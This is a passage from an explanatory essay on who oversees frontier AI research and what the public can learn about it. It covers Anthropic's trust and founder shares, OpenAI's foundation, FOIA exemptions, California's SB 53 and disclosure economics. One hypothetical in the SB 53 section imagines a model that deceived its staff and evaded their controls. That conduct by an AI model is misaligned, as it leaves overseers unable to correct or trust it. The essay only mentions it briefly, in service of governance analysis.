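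Lighthill correctly observed that combinatorial explosion defeated most programs of his day, but his 25-year forecast for research on robots was wrong. He also cited chess programs, which then played no better than human amateurs, as a disappointment. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, just within that 25-year period.

Researchers could identify these errors because the reviews were public. Pankowicz could dispute particular cost figures, and McCarthy could attack Lighthill's published classification. Their objections did little good at the time because the agencies and the British government could cut funding without answering them. But later funders could still read the published reasons and check whether they applied.

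Companies rarely publish a record of such decisions. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, and outsiders learned of it months later when a co-founder mentioned it on a podcast. The decision may well have been sensible, but unlike Lighthill's judgement on the same kind of research, it came with no published report for other roboticists to answer.

### Merit review and programme managers

Agencies control the direction of most public research through thousands of smaller decisions rather than reviews of a whole field. The NSF uses merit review, in which outside experts assess a proposal before the agency funds it. Scientists generally propose their own questions, though often within a programme whose subject the NSF has announced. Reviewers judge whether the work would advance knowledge and benefit society, and for decades each proposal normally had at least three outside reviewers. An NSF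 programme officer weighs their opinions and makes a recommendation, and a more senior official normally decides. In a typical year the NSF rejects about three in four proposals, and rejected applicants can read the reviewers' comments with the names removed.

An AI researcher might ask the NSF to fund a new way to check language models' reasoning. Two reviewers like the idea, but the third points out that another group has shown it fails on long problems. The programme officer could still recommend the grant, perhaps because the proposal addresses that failure, but would have to record why. If the NSF turns the proposal down, the researcher can fix the weakness and apply again.

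Peer review gives outside scientists a real influence on the direction of research, but the public sees little beyond a summary of each successful grant. Critics say that panels prefer safe projects and that reviewers may be judging their rivals. Politicians also have a say. In August 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to have senior political appointees review grants and stating that peer reviewers' recommendations were only advisory.

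DARPA makes little use of such panels. It hires about 100 programme managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years, and each proposes programmes to the agency's leaders. The leaders ask questions based on those set down by George Heilmeier, a director in the 1970s: what the manager is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, what it will cost and how anyone will know whether it has worked. Once they approve a programme, DARPA invites bids. Government staff assess these against published criteria, but the manager has great influence over who gets the money and can end a project that misses its targets.

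DARPA's arrangement is fast, and it lets one person back an idea that a panel would have rejected or drop a field, as Schwartz did. It falls to DARPA's director, the Pentagon and ultimately Congress to check a bad choice. The two agencies therefore offer different precedents for judging companies. The NSF gives independent experts a say before the work begins, while DARPA gives them little say and relies on its managers' superiors.

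### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A private developer has merit reviewers only if it chooses to invite them. Its managers choose the research, its board of directors supervises the managers, and whoever elects the board has final authority. At most companies, the shareholders elect the board. Anthropic has a different arrangement, which is described in its registration statement.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, and Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for that reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust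 Fire The CEO?*. The public cannot enforce the directors' duty, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to sue them for failing to do the balancing. Someone harmed by a reckless research project could not bring such a case.

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Two of them consist of a single share each, and those two shares give their holders control of the company but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

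The people who bought shares in November hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founders also own ordinary shares, about 243 million apiece according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so other shareholders share the remaining 49.9% with them. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The public can influence the Class F votes only if the founders cannot reach a majority. Those votes then generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

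The trustees influence Anthropic's research through the directors they choose. Popular AI notes that, according to Anthropic, the trustees have no authority over daily management or the setting of strategy. If they decided that a research project was too dangerous, they could not cancel it or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade or replace the four directors they had elected, and those four could then outvote the other three and order Amodei to stop the project.

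Even that might fail, because the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, allows the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Before the share sale, investors held the override, and a large enough majority of them could terminate the trust, according to a Fortune article on OpenAI's foundation (2026). The change protects the trustees from shareholders who want faster profits, but it makes the trust more dependent on the people it is meant to supervise.

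The trustees' expertise matters too. Anthropic wants them to have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Some months before the share sale, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. He thought this group could represent concerns about foreign policy or the economy better than concerns about people losing control of AI. Mowshowitz, after reading the filing, similarly complains that the trust is a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The filing provides for five trustees, so the balance could change.

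Outsiders have struggled to work out when Anthropic's trust took control of the company's board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One left in May, and Kingston then counted three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, though he had to guess who had appointed one of them. The registration statement settled what the rules were, about three years after Anthropic first described the trust in public.

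Directors nevertheless have some means of looking at research. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. It also reports that the company is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations committee, which companies normally have to reserve for independent directors.

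The founders' share ends if fewer than three of them remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E stock without paying for it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups elected in different years, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

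Anthropic justifies this arrangement in the filing by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes the aim as insulating them from market forces. This could let them turn down a profitable but dangerous project that ordinary shareholders would demand, but it would protect them equally well if they pursued a dangerous project that shareholders wanted to stop.

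### OpenAI's foundation

Public officials have a formal role at OpenAI because it began in 2015 as a non-profit, and American states supervise charities to make sure they keep to their stated purposes. To turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. They agreed not to object in October 2025, subject to conditions.

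The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can demand safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the foundation had a year to find a second director who was not on that board either. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

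*OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the restructuring published a year after the deal, finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". The foundation is supposed to control the company, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

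The critics also report that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, although OpenAI's president, its chief executive Sam Altman and another director personally owned shares in Cerebras. They add that OpenAI removed the explicit mention of safety from its mission statement and has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. They doubt that a committee of part-time directors can oversee so large a company.

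OpenAI says the non-profit remains in control and that its large stake in the company gives it far more resources for its mission. When OpenAI dissolved one of its safety teams in 2024, it said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. The number of directors who serve both the non-profit and the company is documented, and critics are right about the conflict of interest this creates. The team closures are weaker evidence for the critics' case, because safety work can continue under another name, though outsiders can do little to check whether it has.

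The attorneys general come closer to passing the four-part test than anyone else outside these companies. OpenAI must explain certain decisions to them, and they can ask questions, judge whether it is keeping to the conditions and go to court. But their role is to check that a charity's assets serve its purpose, and the conditions do not require them to approve a research programme. The agreement may also change. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it because its structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

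### Google and Meta

The founders of Google and Meta have kept control through shares with extra votes, and neither company has a trust or foundation above it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each, and together they hold slightly more than half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta through similar shares. These majorities let the founders elect every director.

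*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with those of Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and of The New York Times Company. The Times's structure is the closest match for Anthropic's trust. The company's ordinary shareholders elect 30% of the directors, and holders of another class of shares, mainly the family that has long controlled the paper, elect the rest.

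| Company | Who elects the directors | Public officials with a special say in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share decides the other three | None |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints them all | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | None |

Zuckerberg has used his control to make large changes to the company's direction. In 2021 he renamed it and committed it to building virtual worlds. A year later the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter asking him to cut that spending to $5 billion a year, and many shareholders sold their shares, which lowered the price. Zuckerberg cut jobs and costs but continued the project, and investors could not overrule him. In 2025 he set up a laboratory to pursue "superintelligence", again without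 needing other shareholders' approval.

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at Meta's annual meeting, but they cannot pass one that Zuckerberg opposes. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted activists who tried for years to raise children's safety through such proposals, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The outside pressure that led to this payment concerned harm to people who had already used Meta's products, and would be much harder to apply to a research project whose harms are still hypothetical.

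### The decision to automate AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI systems to take over much of the work of AI research. In October 2025, on the day OpenAI completed the restructuring that the attorneys general had just allowed, Altman announced that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes in stages how AI could come to build itself. In 2023, the company's engineers were copying short pieces of code from a chatbot. By 2026, AI agents could run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. At the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and dates only "20XX?", agents would be able to build and train the next models. Each generation might then produce a more capable successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz considers closing the loop Anthropic's core business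 plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Anthropic warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the same account, Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in AI development and disclosed that its model, Claude, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company adopts. Urging a pause while continuing development can be consistent, since a company may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Mowshowitz finds that this is roughly what Anthropic tells investors. Competition therefore partly determines the direction of Anthropic's research, and neither the trust nor the founders can change that by themselves.

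There is no public record of an outside body that reviewed either company's decision and had the power to refuse it. The SEC examined only what Anthropic told investors about the plan, and the attorneys general examined OpenAI's structure. OpenAI's safety committee could demand safeguards, but it belongs to the foundation, and most of the foundation's directors also run the company. The committee's most explicit power is to halt the release of a model, but a system that does research inside OpenAI could have its main effect before any release. Some laws now require developers to report on risks from using models internally, but this reporting duty does not require them to obtain approval.

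Anthropic's trustees could object by replacing directors, as they could with any other project. They have not said publicly whether they considered this one.

For now, the companies set their own limits. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic disclosed in the November amendment to its filing that it had already used AI to develop models whose jumps in capability its staff recognised only once the models were finished. It promised to keep people involved in developing models even if full automation becomes possible, and said it might write this into its safety framework. It would be easier to hold the company to a rule in that framework than to a sentence in a list of risks, but Anthropic could still change the rule.

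DARPA's attempt to build a thinking machine in the 1980s had little expert review. But DARPA published its plan at the start, and Congress could have ended the programme in any year's budget. Today, Congress could commission a report on the automation of AI research, similar to the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation. ALPAC could count the government's translators and price their work because the government employed them, but a new committee would have to ask Anthropic how much of its research Claude now does.

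## Who has a right to information

If Anthropic declined to answer a congressional committee, Congress could issue a subpoena. Ordinary citizens cannot, so they depend on rights to information. A right to information lets an outsider request something and have a court or another authority enforce the request if the holder refuses. Someone who wants an unpublished report from DARPA, for example, can sue for it. A company that publishes information voluntarily decides what to release and when. Anthropic publishes a great deal about Claude, but a reader who wants a test result it left out can only ask for it.

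### How a request works

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, covers federal agencies but not Congress, the courts or the president's closest staff. Anyone, including foreigners, can request records without giving a reason.

Suppose a student wants to know why DARPA ended a machine-learning project early. She must write to the Pentagon and describe the records she wants, such as the project's final review, because the law does not require officials to answer questions or write anything new. The Pentagon has 20 working days to tell her whether it will comply, though complicated requests can take months or years. Staff remove anything that falls under one of nine exemptions, but they must release the rest of a document if they can reasonably separate it.

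If the Pentagon refuses, the student can appeal within the department and then sue in federal court. The judge looks at the dispute afresh and can read the withheld pages in private. The government has to prove that an exemption applies. If it fails, the judge can order it to release the records and pay the student's legal fees.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, won a case of this kind against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had created the commission in 2018 to advise on AI policy, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it. The group requested the commission's records in February 2019 and later sued. The government argued that the commission was not an agency, but in December 2019 a judge ruled that it was and that FOIA applied. The group could not have used FOIA to get Schmidt's papers from Google, because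 the law does not cover private companies.

A federal grant does not bring a researcher's own files under FOIA either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that data held by a private grant recipient are not agency records unless the agency has obtained them. Since 1999, agencies have had to obtain research data on request if the findings are published and the government relied on them in making binding rules. The National Science Foundation normally releases the proposals it funds, with private and proprietary details removed, but not those it rejects. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether its reviewers are rejecting ideas that deserve funding.

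### Classified and commercial secrets

Two of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI. Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review the classification, but they usually defer to officials on whether a release would cause harm. An agency may also refuse to say whether the records exist. FOIA would have been of little use to someone trying to follow Total Information Awareness's tools after Congress moved them into a classified budget.

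Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court widened it in 2019 in a case about food stamps. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop received in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. The department refused and lost in court. It then stopped contesting the case, but a grocers' trade association took over, as Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) recounts.

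For decades, appeals courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court threw out that test, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show “Substantial Competitive Harm”* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports a six-to-three vote. Stephen Breyer, writing for the three who partly dissented, would have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

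A frontier developer could easily meet the new test. If it gives a federal agency the results of dangerous-capability tests on an unreleased model, and the agency promises to keep them private, the agency can probably withhold them from the public. The decision mattered most for information that companies are required to file, because the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, had protected volunteered information under a looser test since 1992.

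A 2016 amendment to FOIA may limit the effect of the ruling. It allows an agency to withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects. The *Argus Leader* made its request earlier, so the amendment did not apply to its case. Lower courts have since applied it to commercial information but disagree about what kind of harm is enough.

### Publishing without a request

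Federal agencies must also publish inventories of how they use AI, even if nobody requests them, under a 2020 presidential order that Congress reinforced with a statute in 2022. White House rules from April 2025 require agencies to update the inventories at least once a year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries, each describing a use such as sorting benefit claims or searching medical records.

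These inventories help people work out what to request. A journalist who finds that an agency uses AI to detect fraud can ask for the contract and any test results. But GAO found in 2023 that most of the inventories it examined were incomplete, and they generally don't cover basic research. Readers can learn from an entry that an agency uses a company's model, but rarely how the company made it.

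Federal agencies that fund research must make the resulting papers free to read. A 2013 policy let publishers charge for access for the first year. In 2022 the White House told agencies to remove that delay by the end of 2025, and the National Institutes of Health did so for papers accepted from July 2025. The 2022 policy also covers the data behind the papers, with exceptions for privacy and security. It does not require anyone to write a paper, so the public may have nothing to read about a failed project. A company that pays for its own research does not have to publish any of it.

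### Britain's exempt research agency

The public does not always have a right to information about the research it funds. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government modelled on DARPA, funds risky research that might lead to breakthroughs. It started with a budget of £800 million, and its projects include a £59 million programme on AI safety. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request ARIA's records, although DARPA is subject to the American equivalent, as openDemocracy pointed out.

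Ministers said ARIA had to be small and fast, and that answering freedom of information requests would take its staff away from research. In the House of Lords, peers replied that ministers had produced no evidence that requests would overwhelm the agency, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Warn Excluding ARIA From FOI Will Damage Public Trust*. Critics also noted that the Freedom of Information Act already lets most public bodies refuse a request that would take more than about 18 hours' work. The act has exemptions for commercial secrets as well.

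openDemocracy, a news site that opposed the exemption, used the act to ask for the evidence behind it. The business department refused, saying that the material concerned the making of government policy. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner ruled that the department was not entitled to withhold it, as The Data Brief's *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022) reports. Experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) said the released discussions confirmed how weak the case was. The exemption survived.

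John Womersley argued in *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding* that ARIA should not have been exempted, because a blanket exemption "just looks bad", but he thought many of the objections to the exemption were knee-jerk reactions. He is right that such requests have limits. A released email might expose a conflict of interest, but it would not show whether a ten-year investment in new computer chips was sensible. These limits are a reason to use expert review as well, but they do not show that requests would do any harm.

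The exemption does not cover ARIA's parent department, and ARIA tells the public that they may ask the department for any information it holds about the agency. The department's notes of a meeting between ARIA and a minister might therefore be released, while ARIA's own notes of the same meeting would stay private. ARIA still publishes an annual report, and the National Audit Office audits its accounts. Parliament can hold the agency to account, but the exemption deprives the public of their own means of checking what it tells Parliament.

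### Safety reports in a regulator's files

Some laws now require frontier developers to send safety information to public officials. California's lawmakers exempted these reports from public requests for government records.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act: developers' reports of critical safety incidents, their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and warnings from employees responsible for managing such risks. The exemption has no time limit, and officials do not have to weigh the public interest before relying on it. If a developer reported that a model had deceived its staff and evaded their controls, a California resident could not use the Public Records Act to obtain the report.

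The California Legislature justified this by finding that information in the reports might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some details, such as an unrepaired security flaw, but a weaker one for withholding every report permanently. The state's emergency office must publish some information each year from 2027, but only as anonymous totals. Officials may also pass incident and employee reports to state legislators or the federal government. California's exemption would not bind a federal agency that received a report, but the agency could probably withhold it under FOIA's Exemption 4.

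The European Union leaves more room to request information. Its AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to publish only a summary of the training content. Confidentiality rules cover everything that regulators obtain under the article, including trade secrets. *Article 55* applies the same rules to the most powerful models. The Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of those rules, says authorities should protect trade secrets, public security and the effective enforcement of the act.

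EU citizens and residents have a general right to request documents from EU institutions. One person has used it, through the website AsktheEU, to ask the AI Office which researchers helped draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. If someone requested a company's safety documentation, the AI Office could refuse on commercial grounds, unless an overriding public interest justified releasing it.

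A dispute over the social media platform X suggests how such a request might go. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks they create and publish their reports. X published its 2023 report with parts blacked out, and someone asked the European Commission for the full text. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption of non-disclosure, which lets an institution withhold a whole class of documents without examining each one. It argued that releasing the report could damage its investigation of X and the company's commercial interests, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report* (2026).

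The European Ombudsman (2026) rejected the use of that presumption. She had recommended that the Commission assess the report itself, including the censored parts, so as to give the widest possible access. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Commission refused and that she confirmed a finding of maladministration in May 2026. Her findings are not binding. A requester can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts, but someone seeking AI documentation would start from a weaker position, because the AI Act does not require companies to publish most of that documentation.

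### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output, could qualify, as could the recipe for its training data. A trade secret does not have to be registered and is protected for as long as it stays secret. A patent holder, by contrast, must publish the invention and usually gets about 20 years of protection.

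Companies have no general duty to answer questions from the public, so they need trade-secret law to withhold information only when another law requires them to disclose it. Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The developer initially decides what qualifies, and only the state's attorney general can sue over that decision.

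Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade-secret claims as an obstacle to enforcing the EU's AI Act. Such claims are hard to check because anyone who doubts one would need to see the information to judge whether it deserves protection. The EU's highest court partly addressed this problem in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation, and that a court or regulator should examine any trade secrets and decide how much to reveal. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* concludes that secrecy cannot automatically override a duty to be transparent. But the customer was asking about a personal credit decision, which is a much stronger claim to information than curiosity about how a company trains its models.

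### What a government buyer can learn

Government buyers have more leverage than citizens because they can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier answers their questions. The contract can also give them a right to documents, test results or inspections. In guidance from December 2025, the White House told federal agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as system cards and acceptable use policies. Frontier developers already publish many of these, so the agencies may learn little that isn't already public.

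Local governments often start by giving suppliers a questionnaire. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one called the AI FactSheet, written by a coalition of American state and local governments. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

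Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier said only that it had collected its data by "proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some way of measuring performance. Other forms included claims such as 90% accuracy in internal testing but didn't describe what the test contained.

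The coalition keeps a searchable register of completed forms for potential buyers, and some suppliers treated the form as an advertisement. Others feared freedom-of-information law, and one told the researchers that anything written on the form could reach a competitor. The public's right to see government records can therefore lead companies to put less in them. Suppliers also often built their products on models from companies such as OpenAI, so they could not describe the training data because they had never seen it.

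These results show that a city buying a chatbot from a small firm may learn almost nothing about the model inside it. Because the form was voluntary and the suppliers interviewed were small, the results do not show what a large buyer could obtain through a binding contract with a frontier developer. Kuehnert and colleagues also cite earlier research, based on records requests to 42 American agencies, which found that they lacked basic information about AI systems they were already using. In those cases, a citizen's request would fail even if officials wanted to help. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation with suppliers and judging the products by tests and independent audits.

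### Putting a question to the company

Members of the public have no general right to make a frontier developer answer questions about its research. People can compel answers only if they have a particular connection with the company. European privacy law lets people find out what personal data a developer holds about them and get a copy, normally within a month. California gives its residents a similar right. Someone suing a developer can demand evidence relevant to the claim.

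Delaware law also lets Anthropic's shareholders demand certain records, such as the minutes of board meetings. They need a proper purpose connected with their investment, and a shareholder who suspects wrongdoing must offer some evidence of it. Wanting to know whether a new model is dangerous to the public would probably not count as a proper purpose.

The student who asked DARPA about its cancelled project might want to ask Anthropic how much of its research Claude now does. Under SB 53, the report Anthropic publishes with each new frontier model must include a way for her to contact the company, but the law does not require the company to reply.

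## Voluntary disclosure and its limits

If Anthropic ignored the student's letter, she could still find part of the answer in the company's announcement about how much of its code Claude writes. No law required that announcement, and much of what the public knows about frontier AI comes from similar voluntary disclosures. System cards and safety frameworks were also voluntary at first, and although some laws now require them, developers still choose most of the contents.

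Economists have a serious argument for letting companies decide what to disclose. They predict that, under certain conditions, companies will publish almost everything, including results that embarrass them.

### The argument for leaving it to companies

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers will voluntarily disclose the quality of their products if they can prove it. Buyers cannot see the quality themselves, but they know that the seller can. If the seller keeps quiet, buyers suspect the worst, so even a seller of mediocre goods does better by revealing the truth. Economists call this process unravelling.

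Suppose that many developers have tested their models for safety, that their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay more for a safer model. At first, customers assume that any company that doesn't publish its score has the average score, 50. A company that scored 70 loses money by not publishing, so it publishes, as does every other company above 50. The remaining companies have scores between 0 and 50, and customers who notice this lower their guess to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then publish too.

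| Round | Score customers assume for a silent company | Companies that now publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Those between 25 and 50 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Those between 12.5 and 25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Those between 6.25 and 12.5 |

The dividing line halves each round and is below 0.1 after ten. Companies that anticipate these rounds can reach the same result immediately. If *t* is the score at which a company would gain nothing by publishing, then *t* must equal the average score of the silent companies below it, which is *t*/2, so *t* must be zero. A government that accepted this argument would have to punish lies but would not have to require publication.

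The argument holds only if disclosure does a company little harm. If publishing sets a company back by the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because rivals learn from what it reveals, then *t* has to exceed *t*/2 by 10. The line stops at 20, and the worst fifth of companies stay silent. Customers also have to be suspicious of silence. If half of them still assume that silent companies are average, the line stops at about 33. And customers must believe that the company has a result to reveal. If they know that half of all companies, at random, have never run the test, a company with a bad result can hide among them, and the line stops at about 41.

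Finally, outsiders must be able to verify what a company publishes. If a company that scored 10 could claim 90 without anybody finding out, the published scores would be worthless.

### Do people distrust silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the condition about suspicion with a laboratory game played in pairs. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

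If unravelling worked perfectly, every sender with a number above 1 would show it, and a receiver who saw a blank would guess 1. In practice, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. They hid more when they expected receivers to guess high after seeing a blank, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of blank reports unless they were repeatedly told which numbers senders had hidden.

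The game had low stakes and only one number to hide, so the results may not carry over exactly to a company buying software. It was also easier than real life in one respect, because receivers knew that a number existed and that the sender had chosen not to show it. Someone reading a 200-page system card may not know that the company ran a test and left it out. A column on the experiment for VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

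Frontier AI meets the conditions unevenly. Posting a document online costs almost nothing, but the consequences can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied, which gives developers a reason to say little about their training data. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model but cannot test one that is still inside the company. Large business customers can refuse to buy until a developer answers their questions, but users of free chatbots rarely ask any. Readers also get little feedback, because they seldom learn later what a company kept from them.

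The argument is also weaker for severe risks because it assumes that the people who want the information are the ones paying for the product. Customers might reward a developer for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their accounts, but they have less reason to pay extra for one that is less useful to somebody building a weapon, since most of the people at risk are not customers.

### Companies choose what to publish

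Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured what AI companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large, general model on which people build other products.) Its researchers, mostly at American universities, give a company one point for each of 100 items on which it publishes enough information, such as where it got its training data or how much computing power it used. Companies can dispute their scores before publication.

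*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, gives companies an average score of 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Neither change is a simple measure of how willing companies were to disclose information. For the first edition, the researchers searched for information that companies had already published. For the second, they asked companies to write reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 items each. The researchers, a group of academics with no legal powers, obtained this information by asking for it and then publishing the scores, so the rise does not show that companies had become more open of their own accord.

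The researchers then rewrote the indicators for 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they added new items and tightened several old ones, so a company could have published exactly what it did the year before and still lost points. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5, still well below 58. Stanford University (2025) reports the fall "with this change in criteria in mind".

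Some of the decline reflected a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, though the new criteria account for an unknown part of those losses.

Differences between companies in a single year are more reliable because every company faced the same questions. IBM scored 95. The next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, which fits the economic argument, since business customers are the most likely to ask for this information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, they face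 little pressure to disclose more once they have avoided a low rank, even if they are still far from full disclosure.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing they used, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. They were more willing to publish test results. The first limit of voluntary disclosure is therefore selection, since readers see only the evidence a company is comfortable showing. The index cannot correct for this because it gives credit for publishing information, whether or not the information is reassuring. Its scores also partly reflect effort, as companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher.

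Selection also affects which dangers companies mention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, made up of the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They found 539 relevant documents and checked them against a list of 24 AI risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it did not say what it was doing about it.

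Even so, 32 of the top 100 companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62% of the top 1,000, plus or minus eight percentage points. Many of these companies only use AI, so their silence may reflect a lack of interest. That explanation does not apply to developers of general-purpose models. Of the developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the danger of competitors racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe risks.

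The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed in December 2025, when the researchers drew it up. The percentages for developers therefore probably rest on a small group that excludes two of the companies most willing to discuss misalignment. Language models did much of the searching and sorting, and people checked the results. A company may also manage a risk well without writing about it. The low figures show that outsiders cannot learn from these documents how most large companies handle AI risks, not that the companies ignore those risks.

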